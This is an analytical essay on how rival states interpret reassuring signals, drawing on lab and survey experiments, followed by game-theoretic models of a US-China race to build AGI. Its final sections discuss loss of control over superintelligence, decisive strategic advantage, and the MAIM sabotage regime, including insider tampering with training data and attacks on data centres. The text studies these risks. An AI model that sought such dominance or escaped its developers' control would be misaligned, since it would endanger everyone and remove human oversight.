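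These historical cases are no help in estimating how often reassurance works. Writers choose Gorbachev because the Cold War ended and Munich because a world war followed, while historians seldom study small gestures that led nowhere. Leaders also tend to make an offer when they have some reason to think the other side will accept it, as Sadat did after the secret talks in Morocco, so the known attempts may have succeeded more often than attempts made at random would.

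Bowen comes closest to a full list of attempts for one pair of rivals. An appendix to his study names 29 Soviet signals between 1953 and 1989 and marks 19 of them as successful. A signal counts as successful if the Americans judged it correctly, even if they still thought the Soviet Union was hostile, so the success rate of about two in three does not measure how often reassurance worked. The list also includes events that were hardly attempts at reassurance, such as the fall of Khrushchev and the Soviet walkouts from arms talks in 1983. The appendix contradicts Bowen's chapters on three of the nine cases he studied closely, including the Austrian treaty, which it records as a success.

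## Experiments on how people read a rival's signals

Experiments can test on a small scale how a rival's signals change what people believe or do. Researchers choose at random who sees which signal, so that the groups differ on average only in what they have seen, and then compare the groups. Historians cannot make this comparison, because they cannot rerun 1955 without the Austrian treaty to see whether Dulles would have thought differently. Random assignment also removes one problem with the historical record, in which governments tend to make offers when they already expect them to work. The drawback is that participants do not have a leader's responsibility for a country.

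### Kydd's game for real money

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round reassurance game at Purdue University. They paired the players at random for each game. Each player knew his or her own type but knew only the chance that the partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

In the second round, a trustworthy player earned a dollar for mutual restraint, 67 cents for exploiting a partner's restraint, 33 cents if both armed, and nothing for being exploited. An untrustworthy player instead earned a dollar for exploiting a partner's restraint and 67 cents for mutual restraint. These payoffs put the trust threshold at one half, as in the earlier examples. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2 that varied from game to game. Between the rounds, players saw what their partners had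 done, guessed their partners' types for a 50-cent prize, and said how confident they were.

Yoder and Haynes deliberately made the test easy for the model to pass. There were 18 combinations of trust and stakes. According to the model, trustworthy players should show restraint in the first round in 17 of them, and two trustworthy players should always reach mutual restraint in the second round in 14 of them.

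The signals worked as Kydd described. As the first-round stakes rose, untrustworthy players stopped faking restraint sooner than trustworthy players stopped offering it. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the restrained first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Restraint at higher stakes also raised the other player's trust more. Two trustworthy players were most likely to end in mutual restraint when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

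But two trustworthy players reached mutual restraint much less often than the model predicts. Averaged over all levels of trust, the highest rate was just over 40 per cent. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being trustworthy, it was 54 per cent. When the chance was one third, two trustworthy players failed to reach mutual restraint 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Kydd held that trustworthy states can reassure each other however little trust they start with, but in the laboratory low trust made this considerably harder.

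Part of the shortfall arises because one frightened player is enough to make a pair fail. If two players choose independently, each has to show restraint about 73 per cent of the time for the pair to succeed 54 per cent of the time. A population of mostly cooperative people can therefore produce a lot of conflict.

The rest of the shortfall seems to come from pessimism. Yoder and Haynes found that trustworthy players armed in 43.4 per cent of the cases where restraint was their better first move, given how the other players were actually behaving. This cost them money. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, arming earned an average of 65 cents, compared with 91 cents for restraint.

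The players who armed also learned less from what they saw. When a partner showed restraint, they raised their trust by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for players who had shown restraint themselves. They guessed their partners' types correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the restrained players. A dislike of risk may explain why some players armed, but it would not explain why they guessed less accurately. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait that only some people have, and they cite an earlier experiment by Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw that found the same. If so, anarchy does not make everyone pessimistic, and a signal's success depends partly on who is in office when it arrives.

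The lowest level of trust in the experiment was one third, which is higher than one would expect between real enemies. The players had no history with one another and no reason to think that a partner might belong to a wicked nation, so bitter rivals might do worse. Officials might do better than students, as Yoder and Haynes allow, although these students came largely from a strong economics programme and seem to have understood the game.

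The players also met a new partner in each game, so nobody could win over a particular opponent by patience. Psychologists had tested that possibility decades earlier. From the 1970s, Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues at Ohio University ran a long series of laboratory games on elements of Osgood's GRIT scheme, often with an opponent whose moves the experimenters had scripted. When the opponent announced cooperative moves in advance and then carried them out, players cooperated more, and repeated conciliatory acts increased their trust. Equal power helped protect the conciliatory side from exploitation. These results favour Osgood, but experimenters could script an opponent to keep making conciliatory moves. Keeping them up is probably the hardest part for a government, which may lose its nerve or face an election.

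### The same concession in different eyes

Everyone in the laboratory game knows how much the other side gives up by making a concession, but people outside it have to judge this for themselves and may believe what they prefer. Survey experiments can test whether they do by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a rival's behaviour and then asking what they think of the rival.

The Iran nuclear deal suited such a test well. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to give up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, take roughly two thirds of its centrifuges out of use and let inspectors check, in return for relief from sanctions. These terms would have set back a government determined to build a bomb soon. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments about the deal with members of the American public.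 The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs. Americans' views therefore moved further apart in response to the costly signal, which in theory should have brought them closer.

The updating formula shows how odd this is. Suppose a hawk, who is inclined towards force and firmness, puts the chance that Iran is trustworthy at 20 per cent, and a dove, who is inclined towards diplomacy, puts it at 60 per cent. Both believe that 90 per cent of trustworthy governments would sign such a deal and only 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones would. After the signing, the hawk should be at 69 per cent and the dove at 93. The hawk's estimate rises more, and the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 24. But if the hawk alone thinks that 80 per cent of untrustworthy governments would sign, his estimate rises only to 22 per cent and the gap widens to 71 points.

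Kertzer and colleagues explain the pattern by motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept evidence that fits one's general outlook and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. In the example, the hawk would settle on 80 per cent because he had seen what conclusion the lower figure led to. Divided opinion alone cannot prove motivated scepticism, because a hawk who had always believed that dishonest governments sign treaties readily would reach the same conclusion by sound reasoning. Either way, Tehran's problem is that a larger concession of the same kind will mostly please people who were already inclined to welcome it.

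A second study suggests that people other than hawks also have this difficulty. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans in which another state either mobilised or withdrew part of its army. Respondents took even a small mobilisation as good evidence of hostility, but did not find even a large withdrawal convincing as a conciliatory gesture.

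Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Withdrawn troops can return quickly, as Dulles pointed out, and overlooking an attack is usually worse than overlooking an offer. But the asymmetry could seriously worsen a rivalry. If each side adds a brigade one year and removes three the next, both end up with fewer troops, yet each may think worse of the other than before.

Statements reassure rivals even less than withdrawals do, but they help somewhat. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, described a hypothetical non-democratic rising power to staff at American foreign policy think tanks and to a separate sample of the public. They separately varied how the country handled foreign aid and investment and what it said about the existing international order. Behaviour that supported the order generally lowered the perceived threat more than statements did, but friendly statements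 could lower it substantially further when the country's behaviour already followed the usual norms.

This result is more encouraging than Kim's, perhaps because respondents were judging loans and aid projects, which frighten people less than armies do. They could have discounted a rising power's good behaviour, as some Americans discounted China's in the early 2000s, but many evidently gave it some weight. Powers and Strange also separated rhetoric from behaviour, which historians can seldom do because a government that changes its policy usually makes speeches about the change.

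### Olive branches from hawks and doves

Experiments in the United States support the old idea that hawks are the best people to make peace, at least as far as the leader's own public is concerned. Richard Nixon, for example, could visit Mao's China because he was a lifelong anti-communist and nobody at home could accuse him of being soft. For the rival's public, the same kind of reputation is a problem, because people have to decide whether a leader known for threats now means what he says.

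In April and May 2021, researchers asked two samples of American adults, 4,575 people in all, to read about an Arctic stand-off set in 2027. In the scenario, Russia's president announces that he is closing some of his Arctic bases and hopes to find common ground with the United States. Half of the respondents read that he had a reputation for preferring military solutions, and the other half that he preferred diplomacy. Some read that he closed a single base, others that he closed most of them. Respondents then said whether the American president should build more bases, keep the same number or close some.

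In one sample the United States began with nine Arctic bases and Russia with seven, and in the other these numbers were reversed. The table gives the share of respondents who wanted to close American bases in reply, and how much larger that share was when the Russian leader was a dove.

| Starting position and Russian gesture | Wanted to close American bases | Advantage of a dove over a hawk |
|---|---|---|
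| US ahead; Russia closes one of seven | 37% | 16 points |
| US ahead; Russia closes five of seven | 45% | 12 points |
| US behind; Russia closes one of nine | 18% | 3 points |
| US behind; Russia closes seven of nine | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was ahead, a dove who closed one base did clearly better than a hawk who did the same. Respondents were also 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. The researchers had expected a bigger concession to help the hawk catch up, since he had more to prove, but the gap shrank slightly in one sample and grew slightly in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. A leader with a record of hostility may therefore have to concede a great deal before his rival's public treats him like a moderate, if it ever does.

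In the third row of the table, the most instructive for rivals who expect the worst, Russia would still have had eight bases to America's seven. Respondents were again 31 points more likely to think the dove sincere, but this hardly affected what they wanted to do. When Russia had closed seven of its nine bases, support for closing American bases rose to 44 per cent, and respondents who thought the Russian leader's gesture completely sincere were 22 points more likely to want closures than those who thought it completely insincere. Many respondents therefore behaved rather like worst-case planners when Russia would stay ahead, but took its intentions into account when it would no longer be ahead.

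The two halves of the evidence suggest that a pair of leaders might do best if a hawk governs the country where it is hard to win support for peace and a dove governs the other. Reagan and Gorbachev fit this pattern. But so few other pairs have ended a long rivalry that their example is weak evidence, and governments cannot choose each other's leaders anyway.

### Taking the rival's point of view

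Butterfield thought the spiral came from failing to imagine the other side's fear. If he was right, asking people to imagine that fear should calm them.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. In both countries, they found the thinking that security dilemma theory describes, in which people see their own country's moves as defensive and fail to see how the other side perceives them. They found more of it among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them more willing to escalate.

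The effect of imagining the rival's position depended on what people already believed about the rival. Someone who thinks Chinese leaders are nervous will picture a government that a little restraint might calm, while someone who thinks they are ambitious will picture one looking at an opportunity. Both have made an honest effort, but the second now has a more vivid idea of the danger. Even an accurate picture could be alarming, because a person who understands how much the rival fears their country may conclude that the rival is about to arm.

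This is a problem for anyone who recommends empathy as a cure for spirals. Empathy seems to help people who are uncertain about a rival or already half suspect that it is frightened. But the recommendation is mainly meant for people who are convinced that the rival is hostile, and empathy may confirm that conviction.

Empathy has mixed effects on cooperation too. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* (Casler and Groves, 2023) asked Americans to take the perspective of a foreign leader, such as China's or India's, and then asked whether the United States should accept treaty limits, for example on carbon emissions or tactical nuclear weapons. The exercise increased support for cooperation only among people with particular party loyalties.

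One explanation for such results is that people try to understand a rival but misread them. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, devised a way to measure this. She recruited 839 Americans and asked each about either climate change or illegal immigration. Half answered for themselves, rating how relevant nine kinds of harm, from bodily injury to financial loss, were to their concern about the issue and how strongly they felt each of ten emotions. The other half answered the same questions on behalf of "people who are worried" about the issue.

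Worried people do not all think the same, so Landau-Wells scored these guesses against a range of answers rather than a single one. She used the answers of everyone who was at least moderately worried to work out which combinations of answers such a person might plausibly give. A guess counted as accurate if it fell anywhere inside this range. She also generated 500 sets of random answers to see how well somebody would do by chance.

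On average the guessers did better than chance, but only because people who thought the issue dangerous were good at saying why others did. The guesses of those who saw little danger fell inside the range no more often than random answers would have, and in many cases less often. Yet their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but had the wrong sort of person in mind. Sharing the belief that the issue was dangerous raised the odds of an accurate guess by a factor of two to three, even after Landau-Wells controlled for party and ideology. Some participants first considered the worried people's emotions, which several scholars have recommended as a way to understand how others think, but this made no significant difference.

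Her participants were judging fellow citizens on familiar subjects, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Governments judging a rival have much less information to rely on. The finding also bears closely on the security dilemma, in which one side sees no danger in its own weapons and has to work out why the other side does. Acheson could not see how the NATO treaty might frighten an innocent government, and on this evidence, trying harder to see it might not have helped him much.

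In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) concludes from research of this kind that officials still need to understand how China sees things, but that imagining its view is risky because competition makes accuracy more important and bias worse. She reports that Americans tend to project their own outlook onto others, and that Chinese observers view the United States more negatively than Americans view China, although the gap may be closing as American opinion worsens. She recommends "perspective seeking", or collecting information about the other side's view and using it to test one's assumptions. This would involve more language training, more study abroad and slower decisions.

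This sounds right, though Abbe relies partly on broad contrasts between "Western" and "East Asian" habits of thought, which may be a poor guide to how a particular committee in Beijing thinks. Seeking information is also most useful to people who are prepared to learn from it. Many of the most distrustful Americans who read about Iran's concessions gave them little weight.

### Committees, power and haste

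Governments usually judge a rival in meetings, but the experimental evidence that colleagues correct each other's errors is weak.

*Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment comparing how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight. Groups initially judged the adversary significantly more resolved than individuals did, and they changed their minds less when they received new information. In small groups, first impressions may matter more than any later signal, costly or not. Resolve differs from hostility, since a peaceful country may be very willing to defend itself. But if groups are equally slow to revise judgements of hostility, a state that wants to reassure a rival has reason to act early, before the rival's officials have agreed on how hostile it is.

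Groups were as prone to hawkish biases as individuals in three large group experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*. The experiments tested well-known biases, including reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, and seeing a deliberate purpose behind whatever the other side does. The result held whether or not the groups had a leader. Groups with more varied members did no better and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

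Records of real meetings point in a similar direction. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, examined 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Conflictual choices were more likely the more hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own inclinations. The advisers were not randomly assigned, and a president who expects trouble may invite more hawks. Still, a foreign government that has reassured the president may not have reassured his advisers.

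In an experiment with 880 adults in Beijing in July 2021, people saw a rival as more of a threat when they imagined their own country as much stronger. Strength might be expected to make people calmer, because a country with a large margin of safety can wait and see, as Britain could after 1815. To test this, researchers asked participants to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was six months from building a nuclear bomb. Everyone read that there was a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would eventually use its weapons against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour, and the rest that the two were about equal. Those leading the more powerful country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was larger among people who already believed that other countries often have aggressive intentions towards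 China.

A second version, with 1,434 Americans in May 2024, added a weak country. Leaders of the powerful country were more inclined than leaders of the weak one to think that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also much more inclined to attack the neighbour's nuclear sites, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. The proposed explanation is that power makes people rely more on intuition, so they draw on their existing beliefs and give less attention to the other side.

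The larger of these two effects has a simpler explanation. The powerful country also had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the nuclear sites, against 5 per cent for the weak one, and people prefer attacks that are likely to work. The effect on perceived threat is harder to dismiss, but it is small. A 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite provides some support for it outside the laboratory. Those who thought Russian power was growing were more likely to regard the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. That is only a correlation, and people who feel threatened may like to think their country is getting stronger. At the least, these results give no reason to expect a government to become easier to reassure as it becomes more powerful.

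Haste seems to have a similar effect. In *Shooting from the Hip*, forthcoming in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that the deterrence model comes to people intuitively, while careful thought tends to lead towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles and an analysis of American officials' Cold War writings. In a separate experiment about a future crisis over Taiwan, Americans who had to answer quickly were more likely to see China as a serious threat and to believe its intentions were aggressive.

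This finding is surprising because deterrence has a reputation as the cold, calculating choice. Deterrence may still be the right choice, since an intuition that helped people survive may be a good one. But the finding suggests that a conciliatory signal is more likely to work when the people receiving it have time to think, and they have the least time in the middle of a crisis.

### Students, voters and officials

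Most participants in these experiments will never have to answer a real signal from a foreign government, but officials might respond in much the same way. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, collected 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the general public, and found that the two groups responded much more alike than his colleagues supposed. Political scientists have often assumed that officials' training and experience would make them respond differently, but many of the differences in opinion between the two groups came from the groups' make-up, such as age and education, and had little to do with expertise.

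The studies of reassurance mostly suggest that elites react much as the public does. Powers and Strange's think-tank staff responded much like the public. In the Arctic experiment, the respondents who most resembled politicians in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics reacted like everyone else. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested decision-makers themselves, in a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a state look more resolved to them. How credible they found a signal varied more with their general outlook on foreign policy than with their military or political experience.

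That is good evidence that officials respond much as other people do, but weaker evidence of how they respond at work. A member of parliament who fills in a questionnaire has no intelligence briefing, hears from no allies, and loses nothing by being wrong. Yoder and Haynes's players at least had money at stake, but a trustworthy player who was exploited in the second round was only 33 cents worse off than one who had armed. Higher stakes might make people think harder. They would also raise the trust threshold if the loss from exploitation grew faster than the gain from cooperation, so players in a game for such small sums may well show restraint more often than states that fear conquest would.

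Short scenarios also tend to exaggerate the effect of whatever they vary. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, repeated a range of survey experiments with more and less background information. It made little difference whether the situation was hypothetical, but adding detail weakened the effects. In the Arctic scenario, participants read about almost nothing except the Russian gesture. A real announcement about bases would have to compete for attention with other news about the two countries, such as a spy scandal or a trade dispute.

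Elected leaders have to consider how voters will react to a concession, and they may misjudge this. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite and 13,687 ordinary Americans, conducted between 2004 and 2024. They found that the elite consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The study was not specifically about reassuring rivals, but a president who does not respond to a rival's gesture because he or she expects voters to object could be making a similar mistake.

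Nearly all the surveys show people one signal, once, and this is their most important limitation for studying reassurance. Suppose someone begins with 20 per cent trust in a rival and treats each concession as weak evidence, only one and a half times as likely to come from a trustworthy state as from an untrustworthy one. After one concession, trust rises to 27 per cent. If the concessions continued, and each was independent of the last, trust would pass one half after the fourth. Someone with a bad-faith belief who also began at 20 per cent would stay there however many concessions followed. These two people look almost the same in a survey with a single signal, although a patient rival could reassure only the first.

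## Models of an AI race between rivals who fear each other

Winning a rival's trust takes time and repeated chances. Many people who write about artificial intelligence fear that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow neither, because the first to finish might win for good. They usually have the United States and China in mind. AGI is a system that could do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Superintelligence, which might follow soon afterwards, would be far more capable than AGI.

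### How far AI fits the security dilemma

A government that sees its rival building an enormous data centre has to guess what the centre is for. The rival may use the chips to answer customers' questions, search for new drugs or train a system to break into military networks, and a single general-purpose model might serve all three purposes.

The second of Jervis's two variables is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones, which is hard to do with AI. Jervis proposed mobility as a rough test of an offensive weapon, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another continent. People can use the same file to find flaws in software, whether they want to repair them or exploit them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current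 estimates of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing.

Whether attack has the advantage is more disputed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it often does. An engineered disease could spread while doctors were still looking for a cure, and power grids and water systems often run old software that their operators cannot easily stop and repair. But the answer depends a good deal on the target, since a web browser that updates itself every few weeks is much harder to attack.

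These examples come from a discussion of terrorism. Between nuclear powers, the main question is whether AI could take away a state's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might reveal where submarines are hiding, locate mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence effective. If they are right, AI belongs in the worst cell of Jervis's table, where attack has the advantage and nobody can tell a peaceful programme from a hostile one.

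AI fits the security dilemma poorly in one respect. A rival with peaceful aims may still be dangerous, because it may lose control of what it builds. Rendall and colleagues count this as a third danger of a race, besides losing the race and provoking a war. A government would therefore have to convince its rival that it is careful as well as peaceful. But rivals also share an interest in preventing catastrophic accidents, since neither gains if the other has one. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

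### The fear of a decisive strategic advantage

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it is powerful enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser dominance that would leave other states' nuclear deterrents intact.

In these models, such an advantage usually comes from AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that works at 100 times the pace of a human researcher, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A state with a lead of a few months might then extend it to years.

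This possibility makes misplaced trust far more harmful. In the earlier payoff example, the trust threshold rose from 50 to 91 per cent when exploitation meant conquest, with a payoff of −9. If permanent subjection has a payoff of −99, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, and hardly any evidence about a foreign government could justify that much confidence.

Whether a state prefers restraint also depends on the prize. A government that prefers mutual restraint to a temporary lead in missiles, and so counts as trustworthy in the models, might still choose lasting dominance over restraint if AI offered it. Its rival has to allow for this. The small first concessions that Kydd's model relies on are also harder to find if a few months' delay could decide the race. A sudden leap by one side is an extreme case of Powell's commitment problem, because nobody could hold the winner to its promises.

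Fears of this kind have led people to consider attacking first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Some argue that nobody could get such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues summarise, thinks that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner could benefit much from it. Sceptics also point out that somebody would still have to procure, build and use whatever a superintelligence invented.

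These are good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover, but a government would need to be very sure of them before it could relax. Suppose it thinks a rival's lead has only a one in ten chance of being decisive, and that otherwise being exploited is worth 0, as in the original example. Exploitation is then worth −9.9 on average, and the trust threshold is still about 92 per cent. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, much as mistaken faith in the offensive did before 1914. They think the danger is lower because many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, and few governments would start a war over something they see that way.

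### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model combines the danger of losing the race with the danger of an accident.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

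The teams may know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, not even their own. Suppose two bitter enemies, with *e* = 1, both know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by dropping to just under 0.2. It would then have almost a 20 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to letting its enemy win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, where the other team could catch up only by taking no precautions at all. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

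The next table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make this race safer. Surprisingly, it becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race. It probably wouldn't, and if the team was going to win anyway, cutting corners only makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close can each see that a small cut in safety might decide the race.

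In this model, knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing something, but more information does not always increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everything about each other can be safer than teams that know only their own strength. A race is also safe when the leader is known to be far enough ahead to take full precautions. This happens in a quarter of all races in the first row of the table, and the average risk in the remaining races is about 56 per cent.

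### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when two rivals would release an AGI that they both expect to do more harm than good. Each side chooses whether to deploy first. The first to deploy pays the cost of deployment and takes the whole prize. Longer safety research makes the system more likely to be safe, but an unsafe system harms both sides equally, whoever deployed it.

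Suppose the prize is worth 60 points, deployment subtracts 10, ruin subtracts 100 from each side, and the system has an even chance of being safe. Going first has an expected value of 30 − 50 − 10, or −30. Letting the rival go first has an expected value of −50, because the side that waits bears the same risk of ruin and has no chance of the prize. Both sides would therefore rather go first, even though they expect to lose by it. If ruin subtracts 200 instead, the values are −80 and −100, and going first is still better by 20 points.

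The risk of ruin is the same in both options, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which rivals deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows as ruin gets worse. In the example, it runs from 20 to 120 when the loss from ruin is 100, and from 20 to 220 when the loss is 200.

Distrust of a rival's competence adds to the pressure to go first. If one side thinks its rival's system has only a 40 per cent chance of being safe, letting the rival go first is worth −60, and going first is better by 30 points. When ruin is worth −200, the difference grows to 40 points, so a government that fears disaster more has a stronger reason to go before a rival it considers careless.

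All this assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan studies a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that both hold back. Suppose that a player who waits thinks there is a probability *q* that the rival will wait too, in which case neither loses anything. Waiting is then worth −50(1 − *q*), which is better than −30 once *q* is above 0.4. If ruin costs 200, *q* only has to be above 0.2. A larger catastrophe therefore gives a player more reason to wait, unless the player is certain that the rival will deploy, in which case its size makes no difference.

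Tan contrasts the paper's result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from losing control is greater than the advantage of being first.

Tan also expects reliable monitoring to help, at least for a time. If a leader can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy for years, it can stop worrying about being overtaken and work on safety. But once the rival gets close, the side behind may release an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan would combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, to make losing less terrible. In the example, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 45 per cent for rivals to wait as long as someone who counted both sides' losses would want.

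### Why the two models disagree about information

The models of Tan and of Armstrong and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Tan seems to recommend that rivals know more about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues that they know less. But Armstrong and colleagues average over all races, close and uneven, while Tan's hopeful prediction is about a leader who knows that it is well ahead. In both models, such a leader has room to be careful, and a race that both sides know to be close is dangerous.

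*Racing to the Precipice* and Tan still differ on how a team behaves when it doesn't know where its rival stands. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team weighs the probability of each position it might be in and concludes that cutting corners is seldom worthwhile. In Tan's account, a leader without this information behaves much like a worst-case planner, hurrying because it fears that the rival is about to deploy. Tan's assumption is more realistic for rivals who expect the worst of each other, but it remains an assumption, because Tan argues the point about monitoring in words and does not derive it from the equations.

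The models also treat time differently. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Tan's players become safer by waiting. A player who is ahead can therefore use up its lead to become safer, but it needs to know how large the lead is before it dares to wait.

If a government is considering opening its AI laboratories to a rival, the timing may matter more than the decision to open them. Openness would probably reassure both sides early on, when neither could deploy soon. If they are level and nearly finished, it could make both rush to finish first.

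### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a strategic argument without equations. Its players are great powers that can each try for a strategic monopoly and sabotage rivals that try. They learn about each other mainly by spying. The paper predicts a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

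A state would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with a system's training data. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think that missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that anyone could escape the threat by building data centres underground, which would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

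In this argument, the rival's intentions hardly matter. If the rival builds a superintelligence, it will either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else, whatever it says today. Either way the answer is to stop the rival's project, so a government can settle its dilemma of response without first deciding whether the rival is frightened or ambitious. Even a government with a bad-faith belief about the rival could follow the policy, which makes it attractive to people who have given up on trust. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because they think each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

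But states still face a dilemma of interpretation, because they have to decide which projects are bids for dominance and which only serve ordinary customers, and the same chips can be used for both. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They hope that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site is following the rules. They do not expect the standoff to last for ever. If relations improved, the powers might develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

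### Objections to the sabotage regime

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line. A government knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons, but it may not know when a rival's AI research has become intolerable. It would have to act on a forecast, before any harm had occurred, and might attack a harmless project. If it waited for proof, it might be too late to act.

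*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of superintelligence, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for an international moratorium on advanced AI, with air strikes on data centres that broke it. That proposal assumes there is a point at which outsiders can detect progress and still stop it in time to prevent an AI smarter than people. Threatened sabotage depends on the same assumption.

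Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one undiscovered flaw in the messaging program Slack or in an iPhone would be enough. Their answer addresses the problem of secrecy better than the problem of prediction. They also observe that the results of training a large AI system are hard to predict. If the developers cannot tell what their system will be able to do, a spy who reads their messages may not know either.

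The unpredictability of training runs also makes it easier for rivals to misread each other. Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as useful cover for sabotage, since a failed run need not look like an attack. But an innocent failure might also look like sabotage, and a frightened government could retaliate for something its rival never did. Their remedy is for states to agree on what each step of escalation means. Covert sabotage fits awkwardly with this, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and the quietest attacks work by going unnoticed.

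Rivals can also misread protective measures. A state might bury a data centre only to shield it from terrorists, but its rival would see a project it could no longer stop. Missile defence poses the same problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose an understanding like the 1972 treaty against anti-ballistic missiles. They also recommend that developers protect their systems against well-financed terrorists but not against the most determined efforts of the strongest states. Following this advice would leave a government's most valuable technology open to theft by the rival it fears, so a suspicious government seems unlikely to agree.

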